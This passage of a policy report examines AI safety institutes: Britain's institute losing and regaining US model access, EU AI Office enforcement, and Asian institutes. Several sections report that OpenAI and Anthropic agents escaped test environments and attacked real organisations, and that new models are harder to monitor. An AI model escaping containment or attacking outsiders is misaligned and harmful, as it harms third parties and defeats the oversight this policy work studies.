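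Politico's report of the request relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not respond at the time. The request is well supported, with sources in two governments, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

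The senior American official said that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The request is reasonable in itself, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and each additional organisation that holds it makes a leak more likely. The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Britain's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra and the Anthropic models, unless US agencies had finished their own reviews first.

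On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had restored UK access to new AI models after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan said the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", as quoted by The Indian Express. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

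Narayan's on-the-record statement does not establish how much access the institute had lost or recovered. The only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, while Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He also spoke of working to "retain" access, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

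The length of the gap is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House may have made its request before 24 September, and the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of the month. None of the reports gives a date for the request, so it is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

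The Zero Energy results are better evidence that access resumed, at least to OpenAI's models. They include GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than the models in dispute, and disabling its safeguards would normally require OpenAI's help. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Why a developer would agree to a test

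A developer that lets an institute test its model gets expert findings, which help it repair flaws before attackers find them, and credibility with customers and governments. In return it accepts some delay, a risk that the model or its secrets leak, and a chance that the findings lead a government to restrict the product. It will share its model when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

The following figures are invented, and only illustrate how the choice can change. Suppose the findings are worth $6 million to the developer and the credibility $4 million. Testing delays the release by two weeks, at $1.5 million a week. There is a 1% chance of a leak costing $200 million and a 2% chance of a restriction costing $100 million. The expected costs are $3 million for the delay, $2 million for the leak and $2 million for the restriction, so sharing is worth $3 million more than refusing.

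| Invented figures, in $ million | Institute's findings are scarce | Private assessors find most flaws | Britain adds a penalty | White House objects as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert findings | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credibility | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delay | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Leak risk | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Possible restriction | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Retaliation by the White House | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
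| Value of sharing | 3 | −1 | −1 | −31 |
| Value of refusing | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Developer's choice | Shares | Refuses | Shares | Refuses |

In the second case, private assessors already find most of the flaws, so the institute's findings are worth only $2 million and the developer refuses access. OpenAI's four agreements make this a realistic worry, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from American nonprofits and other public bodies. An institute keeps its access partly by finding flaws nobody else can, for example by drawing on classified knowledge.

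A penalty for refusing can reverse that decision. If British law imposed a $5 million fine and the developer thought it had an 80% chance of having to pay, it would expect refusing to cost $4 million. Sharing would cost $1 million, so it would share. Any expected penalty above $1 million would have the same effect.

Ministers could impose a penalty that small without a fine, by publishing the name of each developer that refused, as the MPs suggested in 2024. The embarrassment might outweigh the small burden of sharing. The press named Anthropic in September, when Jones (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, but nothing in the coverage suggests that this affected the company's decision. Naming companies could also damage relations that depend on trust, and a developer that fears a public rebuke may prefer never to start sharing.

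Whether a company benefits from submitting its models for testing also depends on what other developers do. If every rival submits, a company that refuses stands out and customers may ask what it is hiding, but if several refuse, each can justify its refusal by pointing to the others.

### When a foreign government objects

In the last column, the White House has asked the developer not to share. Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance that defying the request would cost it $300 million in lost contracts or new restrictions. That adds $30 million to the expected cost of sharing, far more than the British penalty for refusing. Even a developer that values the institute's work would refuse, because its $3 million gain from sharing would become a $27 million loss.

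Britain could raise its penalty until refusing a test cost more than $31 million. But a company can avoid the penalty by not selling the model in Britain, so raising it above what the British market is worth to the company wouldn't help. If the model would earn $20 million there, a $50 million fine would lead the company to keep it out of Britain, which would then get neither the product nor the test findings.

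A foreign government can also turn its request into an order, as Washington did with its export restriction in June. The developer would then break American law by sharing and British law by refusing, and its headquarters, staff and main computing sites are usually in the United States. Asked in October whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with Washington, Narayan said Britain would go further where it needed to, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. Without America's agreement, Britain can regulate how its hospitals and utilities use AI, but it cannot test an unreleased American model.

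The institute has no adequate substitute for the access that companies and foreign governments can refuse. It can test open models without permission, but they lag behind closed ones. It can also buy access to a closed model after release, but only with the safeguards on. It cannot buy access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations.

The White House's position was open to negotiation, however. British testers had found flaws in several American models, and if the White House wants those models to be secure, it loses free work by shutting the testers out. This may have helped Narayan's case, though the White House has not publicly explained its reversal.

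Narayan did not present whatever the two governments agreed as permanent. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. Neither government has published an agreement that would bind the White House when the next model arrives.

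### Whether the international network offers a substitute

If one institute loses access, another might pass on what it knows. In February 2025 a British minister told the Commons that the UK's institute would test models "open or closed" and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 Britain became its coordinator, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had already done.

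Most of its published technical work consists of joint tests, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They measured academic knowledge, performance in several languages and how often the model invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in method changed the scores, so a government comparing two institutes' reports might mistake a difference in procedure for a difference between models.

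Singapore led the second test, which the network describes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They found that safeguards were stronger in some languages and for some types of harm than others, and that AI systems used to grade the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. An institute that tested only in English and relied on automatic grading could therefore miss a weakness that affects millions of users.

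The third test covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants used both downloadable and closed models and focused on methodological problems, so *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the network's account of the test, contains little information about which models are dangerous. The network does not list the United States as a participant in the second or third test.

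These exercises make members' results easier to compare and let smaller institutes learn from larger ones. None of the exercises required a developer to hand over an unreleased model. An institute usually accesses a closed model through the developer's servers, so it has no copy to share with a partner. It could share its findings only if its agreement with the developer allowed that.

In autumn 2026 the American centre, which had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, was the network member best placed to help. But it belonged to the government that had reportedly made the request, and White House officials were taking closer control of it at the time. Press accounts of the dispute do not mention any member giving the British institute a model or a test result.

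The network's members could still act as a bloc. A developer might leave the British market to avoid a penalty, but it would be much less willing to leave Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia at once. However, the network was built for scientific cooperation, and its members have made no public commitment to act together when a developer refuses one of them.

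## Do institutes tied to a law or a ministry do better?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to let it examine a model. Britain had no such power when it lost access that autumn. By early December the Commission had sent developers at least two rounds of questions, but it had announced no evaluation, restriction or fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited the British institute with safety fixes, but no developer had publicly credited the Commission with one. However, the Commission's powers were only four months old, and the British institute had little to show at that age either. South Korea, Japan and Singapore have tied their institutes to government more loosely. No finding by any of those three institutes is publicly known to have changed a rule, a product or a purchase.

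### What a ministry, a regulator or a court can offer

A ministry can give an institute a budget and access to decision-makers, and the British institute gets both from DSIT. But depending on a ministry lets politicians redirect or silence an institute, as the White House did with the American centre. Ministries also pay on civil service scales, which makes it hard to hire engineers.

A sector regulator controls something that companies need, such as a licence, and can send inspectors. If an institute found that a model often misreads drug doses, a medical devices regulator could refuse to approve a hospital product built on that model, even without power over the model's developer. The drawback is that regulators deal constantly with the same companies, rely on their engineers for information and are often partly funded by their fees. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification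 work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the power to withhold the certificate, but that alone did not make it look closely enough.

A court can order a company to hand over documents, check whether a regulator acted lawfully and award compensation to people who have been harmed. Judges are also harder for politicians to pressure than officials are. But a court can't act until someone brings a case, often after the harm has happened. Cases can also take a very long time. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that ruling in 2024.

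The EU's AI Office is part of a European Commission department, the Commission enforces the AI Act as a regulator, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine on a model's developer, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page.

### The code of practice

Most of the AI Act deals with AI products, but one chapter covers the general-purpose models that companies build them on. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

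The Act doesn't specify how developers should do this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, or two days if the breach disrupts critical infrastructure.

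*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

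### From a question to a fine

| Step | When the Commission can take it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check compliance | August, and again in the autumn |
| Evaluate the model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| Order interim measures | When an apparent breach creates an urgent risk of serious harm | None announced |
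| Request changes or withdrawal from the market | When necessary and appropriate | None announced |
| Open proceedings | When a developer's conduct could justify a fine | Reportedly planned for December or January |
| Fine the developer | After preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply | None |

The Commission will normally start with a request for information, which must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page.

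The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to source code, the servers that host the model, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves). They can ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can see. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' actions, so that the developer does not learn the test questions. The British institute has no right to demand any of this.

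The regulation may also make it harder to find testers. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so it would have to weigh OpenAI's recent agreements with four private assessors before hiring any of those firms. The rule protects evaluations from conflicts of interest, but few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, and developers are hiring many of them.

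If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The developer can instead offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Although the Commission's measures are formally requests, a developer that fails to comply with one can be fined.

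The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives 1% for those breaches.

The Commission's fastest option is interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before proceedings open if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Ordinary cases can last much longer. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years, according to the regulation's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

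### Who does the testing

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The British institute has a larger technical team than that unit but no law to enforce. The Associated Press reported a new enforcement team of 38 at the end of July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*), but it is unclear whether those 38 were in addition to the 140. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

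Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed. The British institute has offered much more for its most senior technical posts. A European Commission (2026) recruitment call in July offered one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total, for posts in the safety and regulation units. Applications closed on 8 September, five weeks after enforcement began. An engineer would have to care a lot about the work to choose one of these contracts over a permanent job at a developer. Some do, and the safety unit has recruited from Google and the British institute.

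Transformer also reported in 2025 that the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By the time enforcement began, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser, and the 60-member Scientific Panel had held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

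The Commission also needs somewhere secure to run the tests. In September it was still working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of a Heise report on the German trade site etailment. Until they are ready, it can test through the developer's servers or appoint outside experts. Its legal right to a model's weights is much less useful while it has nowhere safe to keep them.

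Meanwhile, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added to the office's work by making the Commission the only supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms, and of AI products whose makers also built the underlying model. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the office therefore now oversees AI features in services such as Instagram and Google Search. In October the Commission was still consulting on the procedure for those cases, which covers companies' access to evidence and time limits on fines.

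The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An institute that depends on a large law can have to wait for the rest of that law to be ready.

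The office also promotes the industry it supervises. The European Commission lists "Excellence in AI and Robotics" among the office's six units, alongside units for AI safety and regulation. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* questioned whether one organisation should combine innovation, safety and regulation when their aims often conflict. Nothing published since shows that the industry side of the office has blocked a safety decision.

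### The first four months

The EU's new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked real organisations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". A Commission official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

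The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal note on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

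The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that companies need not answer them. A company may ignore a simple request when the office supervises an AI product, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. For models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request for information.

In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office but that the Commission had no overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had therefore sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where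 they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

This is the best evidence so far of what the legal duty adds. The duty gave the Commission incident reports and a right to ask for more, but the record was incomplete, and a reporting duty cannot produce information the developer does not have.

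The office can also learn what developers know from engineers and contractors, who can report anonymously through a secure inbox in any EU language, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its developer. The inbox could reveal a problem that a developer had decided not to report, whereas voluntary testers normally see only what the company shows them. Nobody has published figures on how many people have used it.

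Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The French technology site KultureGeek reported in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) that the replies arrived on 24 November, but gave no source for the date.

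The companies would have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to address risks that arise from development too. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Court of Justice sided with the companies, the EU would have little power over the stage at which the agents escaped.

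The Commission's earlier cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggest how long this could take. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would produce a fine in early 2029, long after the models involved had been replaced. But a TikTok case moved much faster. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a scheme that paid users of the TikTok Lite app to watch videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days. It also promised to withdraw it permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding in August. The AI Act also lets the Commission make a company's promises binding.

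Politics could also slow a case. Bloomberg noted that the proceedings could raise tensions with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. There are no reports that the Commission has held back for this reason. Campaigners are pushing for enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to use every step up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check them.

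The Commission sent more requests for information on 2 December, when a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images took effect. These requests went to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026), so they were not another use of its powers over models.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

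South Korea has written its institute into law without giving it power over companies. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research organisation. The AI Basic Act allows the science minister to run such an institute but does not require the minister to keep it. The Act lists the institute's tasks, which include studying risks and developing evaluation methods.

The ministry holds the powers instead. Developers whose models pass a very high threshold of training computation must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the minister, who can investigate and order corrections. The largest administrative fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A fine that small would hardly matter to a frontier developer, although a company might still obey to protect its reputation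 or its business in the country.

The clearest Korean case of a finding that changed an AI product came from a different body, the privacy regulator. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the regulator raised concerns about how the company handled personal data. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese firm without their consent. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. The regulator could enforce an existing law against a product already on the market and did not need to test how dangerous the model was.

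An agency under Japan's economy ministry hosts the country's AI safety institute, but a committee drawn from across government coordinates its work. This should make it easier for findings about medical AI or cyberattacks to reach the responsible ministry, because the institute does not first have to persuade a rival department to pass them on. The risk is that no ministry has to act on the findings, even if all of them receive them. Japan's 2025 AI law does not fix this, because it calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties.

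If the Japanese institute has had influence, it was most likely on public procurement. In September 2024 it published guides on evaluating AI systems and on testing them by simulated attack. In May 2025 the government's Digital Agency issued guidelines for ministries that buy and use generative AI, and these cover some of the same risks. The institute's guides may well have influenced the agency's guidelines, but only as general advice. No public document shows that a test by the institute led a ministry to reject a product or change a contract.

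Singapore placed its institute in a university, further from ministers than the other two, and it works closely with the government's media and technology regulator. It has been unusually productive for an institute in that position. It led a ten-language test of safeguards for the international network, which could help any government choosing a chatbot for a multilingual public. No developer or Singaporean agency has publicly said that it changed anything because of the result. The university gives the institute researchers and some distance from politics, but the regulator does not have to act on their findings.

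### Whether the law has made a difference yet

On the public record, the British institute has had more effect on AI models than any of these bodies. The AI Office has published no finding about a particular frontier model, though it may have made some in private. A developer under investigation also has less reason than a voluntary partner to publicly credit its examiner, so the comparison probably overstates the British institute's advantage somewhat.

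The comparison also depends on the starting date. The British institute had little access in its first months, and companies did not describe its successes until nearly two years after it opened. The EU is not behind if we count from August 2026, when the AI Office's legal powers took effect. But the office has existed since 2024 and could have used the time before then to hire testers and build secure facilities. It did some of this, though too slowly to be able to use its powers fully when they took effect.

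The law may already have changed companies' behaviour without a formal decision. Developers accepted a code that commits them to risk assessments and incident reports, and they have presumably prepared for questions from an authority that can fine them. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors fit the Act's requirement for external testing, but the company linked the agreements to the White House accord. Developers had also published their own safety policies before the Act applied, and nobody outside the companies can say how much the law added.

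Legal backing should matter most when a developer does not want to cooperate. Britain could only lobby when it lost access to new models, whereas the European Commission could demand access and fine a company that refused. The EU's market is also larger and harder for developers to abandon. But developers' duties apply to models they place on the EU market. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so the Commission might have had no more right to test it than Britain did.

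## When does a new institute hinder oversight?

An AI safety institute can weaken oversight even if its tests are good. Ministers can cite it as a reason not to legislate, and developers or ministers can present its voluntary tests as approval. It can duplicate other testers' work and draw staff from sector regulators. Governments can also turn its reviews into an informal licence with no published rules and no appeal. British ministers have publicly cited their institute as a reason not to legislate, and unnamed officials in two governments have confirmed an informal hold on new models. There is much less evidence that anyone has presented a test as approval, or that regulators have lost staff.

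### The institute as a reason not to legislate

Narayan, the AI minister, made the argument most fully to MPs on 8 July 2026, in a hearing published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, had asked whether Britain should depend on an institute that cannot require companies to hand over their models. Narayan replied that Britain was the only country apart from the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He said he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access by law. He asked why Britain should switch from an arrangement that was working, but did not rule out a statute later.

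His comparison still roughly holds, because the European Commission's new powers apply to models that developers place on the EU market. But he treats law and voluntary access as alternatives, when a law could leave voluntary agreements in place and apply only if a developer refused access.

The argument is persuasive partly because British governments have made the failure of voluntary measures a condition for legislating. According to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Conservative government said before the 2024 election that it would legislate only if existing measures were inadequate, it had found targeted remedies, it doubted that companies would carry out their voluntary commitments properly, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Under such conditions, every success for the institute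 weakens the case for a law. Failures are harder to count because ministers decline to say which developers have withheld a model.

Ministers have also used the institute to answer calls for compulsory testing. In July 2025 a peer complained in the House of Lords that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without a safety card, which explains how a developer tested its model, and asked whether testing should have a statutory basis. The minister replied that safety was very important and "that is why we formed the AI Security Institute", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Three months later another peer asked whether the institute itself would get binding functions. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered, described its research and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security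 Institute* (2025).

When Parliament asks for compulsory testing, ministers point to the institute, and when it asks for the institute to have powers, they point to the regulators. But the regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a dangerous one, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, and neither can the institute.

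It is less clear that the institute has caused the delay in legislating. Labour promised a law on frontier models in 2024, when the institute was already running, and the minister who cited the institute in July 2025 also said that the government was preparing a consultation on AI legislation. In June 2026 Lord Harper, a Conservative, praised the institute, called for a short law and asked why the government had dropped its commitment to a cross-sector one. Lloyd replied that sector regulators understood their industries best, without mentioning the institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

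The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has used both arguments. In September 2026 he said that "the best guardrails are having things like the AI Safety Institute", according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that by December Reynolds was arguing that domestic legislation could not put the brakes on the most advanced AI. He could make that second argument even if the institute did not exist. Ministers probably had several reasons for not legislating, and the institute made their position easier to defend.

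One objection to an advisory institute is that it cannot stop a dangerous release. Narayan conceded this when Maynard raised it, saying, "We cannot stop those models." He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, so it had to prepare for the risks instead of trying to contain them. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares the institute to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation and supports Labour, accepts that banning a model in Britain would not keep out a virus that someone designed with it abroad. But a ban would work against a product that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, because that harm happens where people use the product.

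Narayan's argument is therefore fairly strong on the worst global risks and weak on products sold in Britain. It is also in tension with *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report that the institute helped to write. Maynard quoted the report's warning of serious and possibly existential harms "without government intervention". Narayan called the existential scenario improbable but said he took it seriously. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents attacked outside organisations, he said he would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*.

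### A test mistaken for an approval

An institute's test has no pass mark, but people may assume that a model the government has tested has passed, because they are used to public bodies that pass or fail the products they test. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

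Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw and that an institute's tests catch six of them. Of the 94 models with a clean result, four are flawed, so a clean result cuts the buyer's risk from 10% to about 4%. If the testers have too little time and catch only three, seven of the remaining 97 models are flawed, and the risk is still about 7%. If the developer announces only that the institute tested its model, without giving the result or any fixes the developer made, the buyer learns almost nothing about the risk.

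The institute does seem to run short of time for testing. Maynard told the July hearing that it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period, and that it had been unable to verify that the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, pointing out that its tests appeared in their safety cards, and offered the committee further detail. But inclusion in a safety card doesn't show that a test was thorough.

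When Maynard asked what comfort he could give the country, Narayan offered the institute's early access and its deep understanding of the models. He also said that "comfort is no grounds for complacency", and he never claimed that the institute had approved anything. This is a mild case of false assurance at most. The evidence that developers gave false assurance is weaker still. In accounts published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws the testers had found and how the companies had responded, without claiming that the testing showed their models were safe.

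Developers also benefit in a subtler way from the capability results. Ritchie notes that the institute's evaluation of Mythos emphasized the model's greater abilities as much as its risks. A government finding that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks is a warning, but it also gives companies that sell security software a reason to use the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has been careful about its claims. Its founding paper ruled out designating any system as safe. The institute has since explained that it uses suites of evaluations because "there is no one test which is the test", and that the field is still an open science. The press sometimes reports these limits, as when the British newspaper Eastern Eye told readers that the institute neither approves nor bans models. But a hospital manager who reads only the developer's launch announcement will not see the disclaimers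 on the institute's website.

American medical device law has a remedy for this. Many devices reach the market after the maker notifies the Food and Drug Administration and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the maker then suggests that this amounts to official approval, federal regulations treat the device as misbranded, which is illegal. The British institute could ask for a similar rule in its access agreements, requiring any developer that mentions a test to state how long the test lasted, which version the institute examined and what it could not check. The unpublished agreements may already contain such a clause.

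### Overlap with other testers and regulators

A new institute gives developers one more body to deal with. OpenAI has agreements with the British institute, the American centre and four private assessors, and must also answer to the European Commission. Each may want engineers' time, a secure connection and a version of the model with its safeguards off. Eastern Eye reports that critics in 2023 feared the British institute would duplicate the companies' own work.

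Some duplication is useful. If two testers each catch 60% of serious flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The gain disappears if both run the same tests and miss the same things. Using common methods in the international network's joint exercises makes results easier to compare but can also lead testers to miss the same flaws. OpenAI chose to bring in its four private assessors, which suggests that it can handle the burden of several outside testers.

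Claims that a body duplicates the work of others also deserve some suspicion when they come from people who want it closed, as they did with the Chemical Safety Board and the Office of Technology Assessment.

Sector regulators could lose more from a new institute than developers do. They could lose authority if ministers treat the institute's view of a model as settling questions about a medical or financial product built on it. They could also lose their few AI specialists to an institute that pays far above ordinary civil service rates. Their work is also growing. The government asked 19 of them in January 2026 for plans to enable safe innovation with AI, and a peer warned that a cyber security bill would add greatly to their workload, according to Westminster Brief.

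No published figures show that British regulators have lost specialists to the institute. The institute also cannot have taken powers over unreleased models from regulators, because regulators never had them. One witness told MPs that the institute "complements the regulatory regimes" and often speaks to officials at Ofcom, according to UK Parliament. These conversations are a good sign, but they do not oblige anyone to pass on a finding.

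South African MPs are discussing how to avoid overlap before any new body exists. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it contained fictitious references. In November a researcher for Parliament's communications committee, Khanyisani Xulu, proposed an AI act that would not create a new regulator, according to iAfrica. A forum would coordinate existing regulators, including those for communications, personal data, competition and consumer protection, and a joint committee of Parliament would oversee it. Xulu's paper is a starting point, not the committee's agreed position. Malatsi's department aims to take its revised policy to Cabinet by March 2027.

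A forum costs little, needs few new specialists and leaves each regulator in charge of the industries it knows. MPs welcomed the research but still worried about overlapping regulators. Their concern is reasonable, because a forum does not decide who leads when two members claim the same case. In Britain, Baroness Lloyd made a similar argument against a single AI regulator for legal services, saying it could duplicate existing functions and create uncertainty.

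Britain already has a forum of this kind, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its main limit, which peers have pointed out, is that regulators that meet regularly can share out the powers they have but cannot fill a gap that none of them covers. In the July 2025 debate, one peer gave the example of an AI system rejecting job applicants without their knowledge, in a field with no competent regulator. Ritchie adds that having no central body causes duplication. If a model must resist attempts to get round its safeguards, a single regulator could ask the few developers who can fix the problem. Without one, several regulators may each make the same demand of thousands of businesses that use the model but cannot change it.

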